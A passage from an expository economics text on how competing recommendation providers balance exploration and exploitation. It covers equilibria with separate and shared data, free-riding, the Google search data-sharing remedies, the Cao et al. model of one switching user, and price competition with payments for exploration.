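But R₂(n₂ + 1) > R₂(n₂) and R₁(n₁ + 1) > R₁(n₁). Combining the inequalities gives R₁(n₁) > R₁(n₁), which is impossible.

The advantage of being where the others are can be large. Suppose an algorithm's total regret after m choices is about √m. A lone user makes T choices and loses about √T. If n users share a provider, they make nT choices and together lose about √(nT), so each of them loses

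√(nT) / n = √(T/n).

The √(NT) that Jagadeesan and colleagues give for N users is the loss of the whole group, which averages √(T/N) per person. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, prove a similar bound for people who pool their data and use Thompson sampling. Each person's regret grows like √(T/N), plus a loss that does not shrink as the group grows.

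The same calculation works for a slower learner, such as epsilon-greedy with a shrinking ε, whose total regret after m choices grows like m^(2/3). Ignoring constants, logarithms and the fixed loss, this is how much reward each user loses over 10,000 visits:

| Users at the provider | Thompson sampling | Epsilon-greedy with shrinking ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 464 |
| 10 | 32 | 215 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
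| 1,000 | 3.2 | 46 |

Suppose 1,000 users are with a provider that uses epsilon-greedy, and its rival offers Thompson sampling but has no users. Each user loses 46 by staying and would lose 100 by moving alone, so nobody moves, even though each would lose only 3.2 if they all moved together. In this example, epsilon-greedy beats Thompson sampling with one user once epsilon-greedy has more than √T users, which is 100 here.

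### A whole range of equilibria

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that both providers can use algorithm A in equilibrium whenever R_A(N) is at least the best R(1), the most that any algorithm could give a lone user. If provider 1 switches to a better algorithm, it is still an equilibrium for every user to choose provider 2, because a user who moved alone would get at most the best R(1). Provider 1 judges its algorithm by that outcome, so it gains nothing by switching.

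If the available algorithms cover every level of reward from the best R(1) to the best R(N), each of those levels is the outcome of some equilibrium. With the table's 1,000 users, each user could lose anywhere from about 3 to 100. No equilibrium gives users less than the best R(1). If both providers gave users less than that even when serving everyone, a provider without users could offer the best algorithm for a lone user and attract at least some of them.

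Providers' pessimism contributes to this, but Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that assuming the opposite would be worse. If each provider expected the most favourable outcome, any algorithm could be an equilibrium as long as both providers used it. Competition would be restored if users could agree to move together to whichever provider had the higher R(N), because both providers would then need the best algorithm for N users. Millions of strangers have no practical way to make such an agreement.

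The lower limit also depends on all users choosing the same provider. If both providers use the same algorithm, it is also an equilibrium for every user to choose by coin toss, but each provider then gets only about half the data. With 100 users and epsilon-greedy, each user would then lose about 126, more than the 100 that a lone user would lose with Thompson sampling.

### What an entrant has to offer

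When one provider enters the market slightly before the other, everyone starts at the earlier one. The entrant wins users only if

R(1) under the entrant's algorithm > R(N) under the incumbent's algorithm.

An incumbent with 1,000 users is therefore safe as long as its users lose no more than 100 each, about 32 times what they would lose if it used Thompson sampling. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that entry can lead to the worst equilibrium in the range, and that a head start in data makes this worse. In the simulations with a head start, by contrast, the entrant had warm-up users of its own, which gave the incumbent a reason to explore.

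The condition assumes that a user who considers moving expects to be the entrant's only user. An entrant that can pay its first users, or bring in data from another business, can attract users more easily. Providers' other motives also influence where in the range a market ends up. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that concern for reputation might raise quality, while earning extra money by recommending certain content might lower it.

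### How this fits with greedy's victory

If users care only about the first round, the range shrinks to a single point. Each provider picks its first options before it has seen any results, so R_A(1) equals R_A(N) for every algorithm, and having more users gives a provider no advantage. Jagadeesan and colleagues use this case to reconcile their results with the finding that the greedy algorithm wins when users are myopic and care only about their immediate reward.

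In the two-option example, users need little patience to prefer a provider that explores. Suppose a single user keeps visiting forever and values each visit β times as much as the one before. After both totals are multiplied by 1 − β to simplify them, trying B first is worth 0.45 + 0.25β and the greedy algorithm is worth 0.5 + 0.025β + 0.1β². These are equal at β = ¼, so a user who values the next visit more than a quarter as much as this one prefers the provider that explores.

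With noisy rewards, a user has to be much more patient to find the necessary trials worthwhile. Jagadeesan and colleagues expect a narrower range of equilibria for somewhat patient users than for fully patient ones.

### Shared data and free-riding

If a large user base can protect a provider with a bad algorithm, one possible remedy is to make providers share their data. Jagadeesan and colleagues model this as a common pool of every user's results. Users then lose no data by switching providers, so an incumbent's size no longer protects it.

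But sharing creates a different problem, because each user would prefer a provider that leaves the exploring to everyone else. When all results go into the same pool, a user's choice of provider determines which options that user gets but barely changes the shared data. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that both providers can use algorithm A in equilibrium exactly when A would also be an equilibrium in a game without providers, where the N users choose their own algorithms and see all the results.

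Suppose everyone knows that A is worth 0.5, while B is still equally likely to be worth 0 or 0.9. Users make a great many visits and value them all equally. A user who knew B's value would choose the better provider and get 0.7 per visit on average. Until somebody tries B, a visit to A yields 0.2 less than that, and a visit to B yields 0.25 less. After one trial of B, nobody loses anything more.

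A lone user does best to try B at once and loses 0.25 in total. With 100 users, everyone would do best if each got B in the first round with a probability of about 6%. At least one user would then almost certainly try B, and each would lose about 0.203 on average.

With shared data, two providers cannot both keep to that plan. If one of them stopped running trials, its users would lose 0.2 in the first round and then almost certainly benefit from a trial at the other provider. Users would move to the provider without trials to save about 0.003 each, but if they all moved, nobody would ever try B.

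In the equilibrium, users must be indifferent between trying B and waiting. Trying it costs 0.25. Waiting costs 0.2 now, and if nobody else tries B in this round, which happens with probability q, the user can try it in the next round for another 0.25. So

0.2 + 0.25q = 0.25, which gives q = 0.2.

With 100 users, each gets B with a probability of about 1.6% per round, and in about one round in five nobody tries it. Each user loses 0.25 on average, the same as a lone user. Pooling their data doesn't reduce this loss, because it leads them to put off exploring.

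### A risky option and a safe one

The proofs use a similar problem with noisy rewards. A safe option has a known average reward, and a risky option's average is either higher or lower than that. A single number then summarizes the data: the probability p that the risky option has the higher average. An algorithm is a rule for how often to take the risky option at each value of p. Thompson sampling, for example, takes it with probability p.

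Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris analysed this problem in *Strategic Experimentation* (1999) and later papers, for a group of people who see each other's results. When people value all rounds equally, there is a formula for each person's loss. At each value of p, the loss is proportional to

(how far my choice falls short of full knowledge) ÷ (outside information + trials by everyone).

Trying the risky option when it looks bad raises the numerator, but it also raises the denominator because the group learns faster. One more trial adds less to the denominator when other people are already exploring more, so each person is tempted to explore less.

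If the group cooperated, everyone would take the risky option above a certain value of p and nobody would take it below that value. In the only symmetric equilibrium, people take the risky option some of the time over a middle range of p, and less often as p falls. When future rewards count for less and there is no outside information, people still take it at some values of p where it looks worse than the safe option, but they gradually cut back as evidence against it accumulates.

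Jagadeesan and colleagues use these results to construct cases in which two providers with shared data always give users less than the best R(N). They also prove that users still get at least the best R(1), as long as extra data never harms users. When users value all rounds equally and a little outside information keeps coming in, they get strictly more than the best R(1) and strictly less than the best R(N).

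So sharing data is better for users than the worst equilibrium with separate data, and worse than the best one. Jagadeesan and colleagues infer that regulators would do better to leave data separate and steer the market towards a good equilibrium. But they don't describe how to steer it, and their analysis of entry suggests that a market left to itself can end up in the worst equilibrium. A regulator who has to choose between data sharing and doing nothing therefore has more reason to choose sharing than their conclusion implies.

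Users in this model cannot change providers once learning begins. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue informally that letting users switch in every round would not change the outcome when providers share data. They leave open whether it would when providers keep their data separate.

### Sharing only with those who explore

The free-riding above relies on everyone receiving the pooled results whatever they do themselves. Barnea and colleagues show that a group can keep exploring if members share only with those who do their part. Their model has no providers. A fixed group of people, or of hospitals comparing treatments, works on the same bandit problem over many rounds. Members choose their own options and decide what to tell each other, and they cannot pay each other or sign binding contracts. In each round:

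1. Each member works out whether staying in the group is worth more than exploring alone. Anyone for whom it isn't leaves for good.
2. The others take the options that a common algorithm assigns to them and tell each other which option they took.
3. They share their rewards, but only with members who took the assigned option.
4. They pass on all the rewards they have received, so that everyone in the group has the same data.

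Members have to check who followed the algorithm before they share rewards. Otherwise, one of them could skip a trial, collect the others' results and leave. With this check, nobody gains by breaking the rules while the others follow them.

In the example where A is worth exactly 0.5, a member who is told to try B but takes A instead loses 0.2 in that round. The others then cut this member off, so the member has to try B alone and loses another 0.25. A member who refuses therefore loses 0.45 in total, compared with 0.25 for one who complies.

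When the common algorithm gives all members the same option in each round, Barnea and colleagues prove that members do at least as well as they would if everyone cooperated. The guarantee is weaker when some members have to explore more than others. A member who learns that they must do most of the exploring next may prefer to leave, the next one may do the same, and in the worst case the group breaks up immediately. Members also need to be able to prove which options they took and what rewards they got. Cooperation is only one of the possible equilibria. In another, everyone explores alone, and in a third, one member explores and publishes the results while the rest free-ride.

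A law that gave every provider the pooled data unconditionally would rule out this kind of arrangement, because nobody could cut off a provider that never explored. The law would be closer to the procedure above if it gave data only to providers that contributed their own results.

### Providers that learn only from users who prefer them

Users in the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues all want the same thing, so they gather at one provider. When users have different tastes, the market can split, and each provider sees only part of the population. Narang and colleagues describe this overspecialization trap.

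Suppose half of all people watch only comedies and the other half only documentaries, and two film sites start with one group each. The comedy site gets very good at predicting which comedies people will like but learns nothing about documentaries, so documentary fans who compare the sites have no reason to try the comedy site. A single model could serve both groups well, but neither site gets the data needed to build one.

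Narang and colleagues' proof that training always ends this way covers only markets where at least half of choices follow fixed preferences instead of quality. When fewer choices do, training may have several possible end points, and the starting models determine which one the market reaches. They could not calculate the outcome in that case, but their experiments showed similar effects.

The proposed remedy is for a provider to query a rival's model. The provider sends the rival's model examples of users that the provider never sees, treats the answers as correct, and trains on them along with feedback from its own users. A film site could do this by opening an account with its competitor. Developers of language models do something similar, called distillation, when they train one model on another's outputs. In experiments with film ratings, US census data and Amazon reviews, ordinary training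 left some models with poor accuracy across the whole population, and querying rivals corrected this.

If there is no known market leader to query, a provider can query several rivals instead, as long as most of them perform well overall. Querying also shares data without the rival's consent, so it probably leads to some of the same free-riding.

### Court orders to share search data

The US government's antitrust case against Google is an attempt to force a dominant provider to share user data. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in text ads on search pages. In September 2025, he ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" some of its search index and data on how users interact with its results, but no ads data (Fortune, 2025). Google must also supply these competitors with search results and ads. A technical committee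 is to help enforce the remedies for six years. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) dates the final judgment to December 2025.

The reasoning behind the order resembles the argument about incumbents. According to a commentary by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the judge treated Google's scale as one of the "fruits" of its illegal conduct and considered data sharing a reasonable way to address it.

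Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to suspend the sharing requirements during the appeal. The judge refused in May, because the sharing was still months away and Google could not yet show that it would suffer harm. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* quotes the ruling, which described licence terms, privacy safeguards and the list of qualified competitors as "far from established". Google may ask again, since the judge denied the request without prejudice (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026).

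The government and the states accept the monopoly finding but object in the appeals court that the judge let Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google is asking the court to throw out the finding itself (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for priority so that the court could hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google has also complained to the trial court that the enforcers are demanding measures beyond the order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). As of early December 2026, the appeal is undecided and the details of the order are still in dispute.

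Under the order, Google's rivals would get its data without contributing their own, unlike in the model's shared pool. This would make entry easier but may weaken Google's incentive to explore. How much it weakens that incentive depends on how many users Google could lose, and the field studies of search suggest that few would leave.

Southern (2026), in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*, reports that binding European Union rules from July 2026 also require Google to share anonymized search data with eligible rival search engines and with AI chatbots that can search. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, these companies get daily records and five years of access at prices based on cost. Google tried to remove more than 90% of unique queries from the data but lost. In the experiment with the search engine Cliqz, rare queries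 were the ones for which more data still improved the results, so removing them would have made the data much less useful to a small rival.

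## One patient user who moves between two providers

Many people switch between several video or music apps within minutes, whereas the patient users in the previous model commit to one provider. Cao and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2024) study two providers competing for one user who keeps coming back but can leave at any moment. They find that both providers still explore, and that how much they explore depends on the user's patience and not on the providers' own.

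Another difference is that the provider is trying to learn what one person likes, rather than which option is best for everyone.

### Mainstream and niche content

At each moment, a provider recommends either mainstream content or one of two kinds of niche content. Every user likes mainstream content with probability c. Each user also has a preferred niche kind, which they like with probability α, and they like the other kind with probability 1 − α. Cao and colleagues assume that α > c > ½. Each like is worth 1 to the provider, for example through advertising, and 1 to the user.

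Mainstream content teaches the provider nothing, because all users respond to it in the same way. Only niche content reveals a user's taste.

For example, suppose a video app can recommend a hit song, a chess video or a woodworking video, with α = 0.8 and c = 0.7. Let the app's belief λ be the probability it assigns to this user preferring chess. The user then likes a chess video with probability 0.2 + 0.6λ. At λ = 0.5 that is 0.5, compared with 0.7 for the hit song. The app starts with a hint about the user's taste that is right with some known probability. Since the two niche kinds are symmetric, we can call the more likely one chess and consider only beliefs above one half.

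### When a monopolist gives up on niche content

A greedy provider, which the paper calls myopic, recommends chess whenever it has a better chance of a like than the hit song. That happens when λ is above

λ* = (c − (1 − α)) / (2α − 1) = 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83.

A forward-looking provider maximizes the total value of present and future likes. With discount rate r, a like one unit of time (roughly one recommendation) in the future counts e^(−r) as much as a like now, or a little over half at r = 0.6.

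Once this provider switches to mainstream content, it stops learning, so its belief stays put and it never switches back. Its only real decision is when to give up on niche content. Cao and colleagues show that it should do so when λ falls to

λ̂ = (c − (1 − α)) / ( (2α − 1) + 2(α − c)/(γ − 1) ), where γ = √( 1 + 8rα(1 − α)/(2α − 1)² ).

This threshold is always lower than the greedy one, because its denominator has an extra positive term. The term shrinks as r grows, because a more impatient provider puts less value on what it learns. At r = 0.6, γ is 1.77, the extra term is 0.26, and λ̂ = 0.5/0.86 ≈ 0.58. At that belief a chess video has a 0.55 chance of a like, so the provider accepts a loss of 0.15 per recommendation in order to learn. If r is below about 0.35, the formula gives a threshold under one half, and the provider never recommends mainstream content.

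Suppose the starting hint is right for 88% of users. In the long run, the provider either becomes certain of a user's taste or gives up when its belief falls to the threshold. Its beliefs across users must still average 0.88, so with the forward-looking algorithm, whose threshold is 0.58, 71% of users end up with the right niche content (0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.58 = 0.88). With the greedy algorithm, only 28% do.

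Greedy learning does no better here than not learning at all. In the long run 28% of users like what they get with probability 0.8 and 72% with probability 0.7, an average of 0.728. A provider that never updated and sent everyone the niche kind suggested by the hint would also average 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.728. Greedy gains nothing by switching to mainstream content because it switches exactly when niche and mainstream content are equally good.

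The forward-looking algorithm gains most when the starting belief is exactly at the greedy threshold, and even there it adds only about 5% to the monopolist's revenue in this example. The gain is smaller with a weaker hint because learning takes longer and costs more, and with a stronger hint because there is less left to learn.

### The user's own bandit problem

Two providers each have their own niche content, and the user's taste for one provider's niche is independent of their taste for the other's. The user sees what both currently recommend, chooses which one to visit, and can switch freely. Each provider learns only from its own visits. If both recommend mainstream content, the user divides visits evenly between them.

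The user doesn't know their own niche taste either, but sees the same results as the provider and so shares its belief about that taste. Cao and colleagues need this assumption because a user who knew their taste would leave after one wrong recommendation and stay after a right one, so the provider would learn the taste immediately.

The user therefore faces a bandit problem in which the options are the two providers. The user compares them by an *index* for each one's niche content, which is the guaranteed chance of a like that the user would find equally attractive. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) credits Gittins and Jones with the first proof that always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal. For a user with a discount rate of 1, a chess video at λ = 0.7 has an index of 0.72, so this user would choose it over the hit song. The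 video's chance of a like is only 0.62, and the extra 0.10 is what the user expects to gain from better recommendations later.

### Why the providers' patience drops out

In equilibrium, each provider recommends niche content exactly when its belief is above λ̂ᵤ, the forward-looking threshold calculated with the user's discount rate.

1. A like is worth the same to the user and the provider. A user who can get niche content from one provider and mainstream content from the other therefore faces the monopolist's problem, except that the user's own discount rate applies. The user takes the niche content only while the belief is above λ̂ᵤ.
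2. Suppose a very patient provider keeps recommending niche content below λ̂ᵤ. If its rival offers mainstream content, the user goes there. The provider earns nothing and, because it gets no results, learns nothing. Its patience is no use to it.
3. Suppose a very impatient provider recommends mainstream content above λ̂ᵤ. If the rival offers niche content that the user prefers to mainstream, the provider gets no visits. If the rival also offers mainstream content, the provider gets half the visits, which bring in 0.35 per moment in the example. Niche content would bring in every visit, with at least a 0.5 chance of a like, so the provider does better with it straight away.

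None of these steps depends on the provider's discount rate. Cao and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium that holds for every pair of starting beliefs and in which each provider's choice depends only on its own belief. It also gives the user the highest possible utility, because one of the providers always offers what the user would pick from a full menu.

Even a rival that only recommends mainstream content is enough to force the same threshold on a provider that could otherwise explore as much as it liked.

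### Exploration at different levels of patience

The table shows the threshold for several kinds of user, with α = 0.8 and c = 0.7. The last column is for a provider whose hint is right for 88% of users and whose rival offers only mainstream content.

| User's discount rate | Threshold λ̂ᵤ | Loss accepted at the threshold | Users who end up with the right niche content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none (always niche) | up to 0.20 | 100% |
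| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 71% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 34% |
| Fully myopic | 0.83 | 0 | 28% |

A monopolist with a discount rate of 0.6 would be at 0.58 and 71% however patient the user is. If the user is less patient than the monopolist, competition reduces exploration, but eliminates it only in the limit of a fully myopic user (an infinite discount rate), where λ̂ᵤ equals the greedy threshold. The 28% who still get the right niche content do so because greedy's ordinary recommendations happened to confirm the hint.

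If the user is more patient than the provider, competition increases exploration (top row). The paper's headline result, that competing providers exploit more than a monopolist does, therefore depends on users being less patient than providers. Cao and colleagues support that assumption with studies of short attention spans. In one, a delay of a tenth of a second in loading a shopping page cut the share of visitors who bought something by 7%. In another, mobile users of Facebook spent an average of 1.7 seconds on each item. This is fairly weak evidence, because someone who scrolls past a dull post in a second may care a great deal about how good their feed will be next month.

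Exploration also depends on how consistent a user's taste is. With a user's discount rate of 1, the threshold is 0.64 for a provider with α = 0.8 but 0.80 for one with α = 0.75. The second provider stops trying niche content much sooner because responses are weaker evidence of the user's taste and a good match is worth less.

Cao and colleagues predict that music streaming services, which compete closely, recommend more mainstream content than YouTube does. They also predict that TikTok's recommendations became more mainstream once Facebook, Instagram and YouTube moved into short videos. They don't test either prediction, and an algorithm can also favour popular items for other reasons, such as having more data on them.

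### When a better algorithm hurts the user

Under competition, users always gain when both providers upgrade from the greedy algorithm to the forward-looking one, because the equilibrium is the outcome that is best for the user. A monopolist explores according to its own patience, and an impatient user cannot switch to another provider.

Suppose a monopolist with a discount rate of 0.6 starts with a belief of 0.7. The greedy algorithm would recommend the hit song forever, for a 0.7 chance of a like. The forward-looking algorithm starts with chess videos, for a 0.62 chance, but its recommendations improve later. For a user as patient as the monopolist, its average chance of a like, weighted by how much the user cares about each moment, is 0.709. For a user with a discount rate of 3, the average is only 0.678. Upgrading from the greedy to the forward-looking algorithm leaves users worse off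 if their discount rate is above about 1.04.

Cao and colleagues state this result without any condition on the starting belief, but it seems to need one. If the belief starts at 0.83 or above, both algorithms begin with niche content. When the belief falls to 0.83, the greedy algorithm switches to mainstream content, which has a 0.7 chance of a like. The forward-looking algorithm continues with niche content, which at that belief also has an average chance of 0.7. Some users' results then get worse, and when their belief reaches 0.58 they get mainstream content, with a 0.7 chance of a like instead of 0.55. For users who start at 0.83 or above, the average chance of a like is therefore never lower than under the greedy algorithm, however impatient they are. The harm falls on users about whom the monopolist knows something but not much, those with starting beliefs between 0.58 and 0.83.

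### Paying for the upgrade

An algorithm that plans ahead costs money to build, so Cao and colleagues add a stage in which each provider decides whether to pay a fixed cost to upgrade to one. A provider that upgrades should use the threshold λ̂ᵤ even if its rival stays greedy.

They simulated the providers' revenue with α = 0.75, c = 0.6 and starting beliefs of 0.7. The greedy threshold for this α and c is exactly 0.7, so two greedy providers recommend mainstream content forever and share the visits equally. The paper lists a provider discount rate of 0.01, but its revenue figures fit a rate of 0.1, so the relative sizes of the figures are more useful than the figures themselves. In the table, each of two greedy providers earns 100. The first figure is simulated, and the one in brackets is the exact solution of the same model at a rate of 0.1.

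| User's discount rate | Only provider to upgrade | Its greedy rival | Each provider, if both upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 (162) | 32 (55) | 119 (114) |
| 10 | 160 (126) | 59 (81) | 115 (107) |
| 100 | 135 (109) | 76 (93) | 110 (103) |
| 1,000 | 126 (103) | 82 (98) | 108 (101) |

The simulation exaggerates the gains, probably because it moves forward in steps. The belief typically changes by about 0.05 in a single step, so a provider often continues well past the threshold before it stops. For a user with a discount rate of 1,000, the threshold is only about 0.005 below the starting belief, and the upgrade should be worth almost nothing. The simulated and exact figures follow the same pattern, and the examples below use the exact ones.

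Suppose the upgrade costs 40 and the user's discount rate is 1. If the rival stays greedy, a provider that upgrades ends up with 162 − 40 = 122 instead of 100. If the rival upgrades, a provider that also upgrades ends up with 114 − 40 = 74 instead of 55. Each provider is better off upgrading whatever the other does, so both upgrade and end up with 74 each, when they would have had 100 each if neither had upgraded. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and it happens at any upgrade cost between 14 and 58. The upgrade takes visits from the rival, so most of its advantage cancels out when both providers have it.

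If the user's discount rate is 10, a provider that upgrades alone would earn 126 − 40 = 86, less than the 100 each earns when neither upgrades, so neither does. Both providers can therefore benefit from a more impatient user. Cheaper technology can hurt them if the cost falls into the range where both buy it.

A monopolist with the same numbers gets every visit, earns 200 with the greedy algorithm, and would gain 35 from the upgrade. A provider competing with a greedy rival gains 62 from the upgrade when the user's discount rate is 1, but only 26 at a rate of 10 and 9 at a rate of 100. So competition lowers the return on the upgrade only when the user is impatient enough. When the user is more patient, the upgrade is worth more to a competing provider than to a monopolist because it can take visits from the rival.

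Cao and colleagues see a possible conflict between the policy aims of encouraging innovation and protecting users. When users are impatient, a monopolist is more likely than competing providers to develop the forward-looking algorithm, but it may harm users with it, whereas competing providers would use it to help them. They suggest teaching people how their choices today affect what they see later, since more patient users would get better recommendations and give competing providers more reason to improve.

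Competition encourages providers to learn from ordinary use even where it discourages them from exploring. A monopolist gains nothing by using the greedy algorithm instead of one that never updates its beliefs, as the example with the 88% hint showed. With a mainstream rival, a provider that never updated would lose disappointed users altogether, while a greedy one can switch to mainstream content and keep half their visits.

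### What changes from the one-time-user models

In the HardMax duopoly of Aridor and colleagues, any provider that deviates from a greedy strategy loses the whole market. In the model of Cao and colleagues, two providers keep exploring mainly because the user who receives a poor recommendation also benefits from the exploration. When that user is fully myopic, this reason disappears, and providers should be greedy in both models.

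A provider can win back the returning user because the user sees how each recommendation turned out. After a few bad ones, the leader's index can drop below its rival's, and the user goes back to the rival, which has the same data as when the user left. With one-time users, who don't see earlier results, a greedy provider that gets ahead stays ahead.

The monopolist explores because providers here earn money from likes instead of maximizing market share. The left half of the inverted U disappears, as in the earlier example of providers that earn more from satisfied users. When users are impatient, the monopolist explores most.

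Finally, a provider learns nothing about one user from another. A large provider therefore lacks the advantage that lets it keep its users with a bad algorithm in the model where many users each commit to a provider. Competition can also give the user the best possible outcome, because what a provider tries on that user affects no other user.

### Limits of the model

Real recommenders learn a lot from other people with similar tastes, which Cao and colleagues leave out. If a trial on one user also helped others, the exploration that is best for that user would no longer be best for users as a group. A provider that explored more to help the others would lose this user to its rival, so competition would probably lead to too little exploration, as it does with one-time users.

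The model has only two kinds of niche content, so a user's dislike of one is evidence that they like the other. A real catalogue has thousands of kinds, so a provider would need many more trials to find the right one, and the user would have to be more patient. The model also has only two providers, whose niche content is unrelated. If a taste for chess videos on one app predicted a taste for them on the other, a user could learn what they like from one provider and use that knowledge at its rival.

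The result that upgrades always help under competition depends on the user knowing how well each provider understands them. In the model of Zheng and colleagues, platforms can exaggerate. If users' agents keep no record of past claims, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum. The agents then choose at random, so a user gets only the average of what the platforms offer.

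Providers in the main model don't set prices or choose how much advertising to show. In an extension, a monopolist chooses its advertising level. More ads earn more per view but make people watch less. Less viewing slows learning, so a provider that plans ahead shows fewer ads while it is still finding out what a user likes. Cao and colleagues don't analyze this choice when the user can switch to a rival.

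## Providers that compete on price

In the models so far, a provider can keep a user only by offering a better expected reward than its rival, and a trial lowers that reward. A provider that sets prices can charge less, or even pay the user, when it runs a trial, and earn the money back later. Under HardMax, this can reverse the result of the competition.

### Buying one user in the two-option example

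In the duel without prices, a greedy provider beat one with the BIC schedule because user 2 expected 0.5125 from the greedy provider and 0.5 from the other. Suppose the exploring provider pays user 2 the missing 0.0125, plus a trifle to break the tie. User 2 accepts, and the offers before any further payment are:

| Expected reward | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
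| Greedy provider | 0.5125 | 0.5125 | 0.5125 | 0.5125 |
| Provider with the BIC schedule | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.7 |

The exploring provider captures the whole market with one payment. The greedy provider has served at most one user, so its offer doesn't change, while the exploring provider learns from everyone who arrives. A provider using Thompson sampling also needs to make only one payment, of 0.025 to user 1.

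The provider has to charge later users to recover the cost. A greedy provider never offers more than 0.625, however much it learns, so from user 5 on the exploring provider can charge at least 0.075 per visit, six times what it paid, without losing any users. It could charge up to 0.1875 against this rival, which has learned almost nothing.

The calculation assumes that later users know about the payment. If user 3 hadn't heard of it, they would choose the greedy provider, as in the duel without prices. The calculation also assumes that results stay private. If the rival could see B's value, it would offer 0.7 as well, so neither provider could charge for better service and the exploring provider would never get its money back.

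The rival may also pay users. Suppose there are 1,000 users, both providers want money instead of market share, and whoever loses user 2 stops paying users. If the greedy provider wins user 2, it can charge user 3 up to 0.075 and each later user 0.125, for a total of about 124.7. The exploring provider could collect about 186.9 if it wins, so it can outbid its rival by paying user 2 slightly more than 124.7 and still keep about 62. That payment is unrealistically large for one visit, and real providers would spread it over many early users, but the provider with the better algorithm can still afford to pay more. In this example, it can do so in any market of at least five users.

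### Paying users when there is no rival

Peter Frazier and co-authors studied payments by a single provider in *Incentivizing exploration* (2014). The users are myopic and take the option with the highest expected reward given all past results, unless the provider pays them to take another. One application is a funding agency that pays scientists to do high-risk research.

Payments can get users to explore even when recommendations can't. For example, when everyone knows that A is worth exactly 0.5, a payment of 0.05 gets a user to try B. In the ordinary two-option example, the provider should pay user 1 the 0.05 immediately. Waiting would mean paying 0.15 to user 2 if A turns out to be worth 0.6, for an average payment of 0.075.

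To state the general trade-off, let OPT be the total reward that a provider could achieve if it could simply assign options to users, with each visit counting γ times as much as the one before. Suppose the provider spends at most a fraction b of OPT on payments and loses at most a fraction ℓ of OPT in reward. Frazier and co-authors proved that it can do this in every bandit problem if

√b + √ℓ > √γ,

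and that if the left side is smaller than the right, there are problems in which it can't. With γ = 0.9, the limits are:

| Payments, as a share of OPT | 0% | 1% | 10% | 22.5% | 40% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss of reward, as a share of OPT | 90% | 72% | 40% | 22.5% | 10% | 0% |

The first few payments help the most. To reach these limits, the provider lets each user choose freely with some probability and otherwise pays them to take the option that is best in the long run.

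These are worst cases, and many problems need much smaller payments. In the two-option example with γ = 0.9, OPT is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.7/0.1 = 6.75, and a single payment of 0.05, about 0.7% of OPT, is enough to avoid losing any reward.

In this model, the presence of a rival would not increase what a provider has to pay for a trial, because users who see all results can already choose the option that looks best so far. But the rival would learn the outcome for free, so the provider that paid for the trial would find it hard to recover the money.

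### Two providers and one returning user

*Learning and Strategic Pricing* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 1996) models providers that compete on price for a single returning user. Each provider has only one option, and at first nobody knows how much the user will like it. On every visit the providers post prices, the user picks a provider, and everyone sees the outcome. If prices were fixed, the user would face an ordinary bandit problem with the providers as its options.

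Let x_A and x_B be the expected rewards of the two options on current data, and suppose that serving the user costs nothing. In the equilibrium that Bergemann and Välimäki single out, the provider that gets the visit charges

price = its own expected reward − its rival's expected reward.

This is the price in a market where there is nothing left to learn. The rival sets a price at which it is indifferent between serving the user and not. Kehoe, Larsen and Pastorino (2022), in *Dynamic Competition in the Era of Big Data*, call this the cautious equilibrium and reprove the results in a more general model.

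Suppose one provider has option A, worth 0.5 on average, and the other has option B, which is worth either 0.9 or nothing and averages 0.45. If the user and both providers value the next visit more than a quarter as much as this one, it is best to try B first. B's provider then charges 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, so it pays the user 0.05. If B turns out to be worth 0.9, its provider charges 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 from then on. If B turns out to be worthless, A's provider charges everything A is worth, 0.5 on average.

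| | First visit | Average later visit |
|---|---|---|
| User, after payments | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Provider with B | −0.05 | 0.2 |
| Provider with A | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.7 |

Providers charge less than cost whenever the option worth trying currently looks worse. The low price removes the risk for the user, who gets as much from the first visit as A would have given for free.

Bergemann and Välimäki prove that experimentation is efficient, meaning that the user tries each option exactly when that maximizes the combined payoff of all three parties. To see why, write V_A(A) for the future profits of A's provider if the user picks A now and V_A(B) if the user picks B, and use V_B and U in the same way for the other provider and the user. A's provider is willing to go below cost by up to V_A(A) − V_A(B), which is what it gains by being chosen, and B's provider by up to V_B(B) − V_B(A). At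 those prices the user picks A if

x_A + V_A(A) − V_A(B) + U(A) > x_B + V_B(B) − V_B(A) + U(B).

Adding V_A(B) + V_B(A) to both sides gives

x_A + V_A(A) + V_B(A) + U(A) > x_B + V_A(B) + V_B(B) + U(B),

which compares the total payoffs of the two choices. The bids carry everyone's stake in what the user learns.

The argument requires exactly two providers. With three, the one furthest behind may care a great deal which of the other two gets the visit, but it can't express that preference through its own bid. Kehoe and colleagues construct an example in which this makes the outcome inefficient.

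### Many users who learn from each other

Bergemann and Välimäki (2000), in *Experimentation in Markets*, study a new product of unknown quality that many users can buy and whose performance everyone can observe. They find too much experimentation in a single market, even though each user would like the others to go first.

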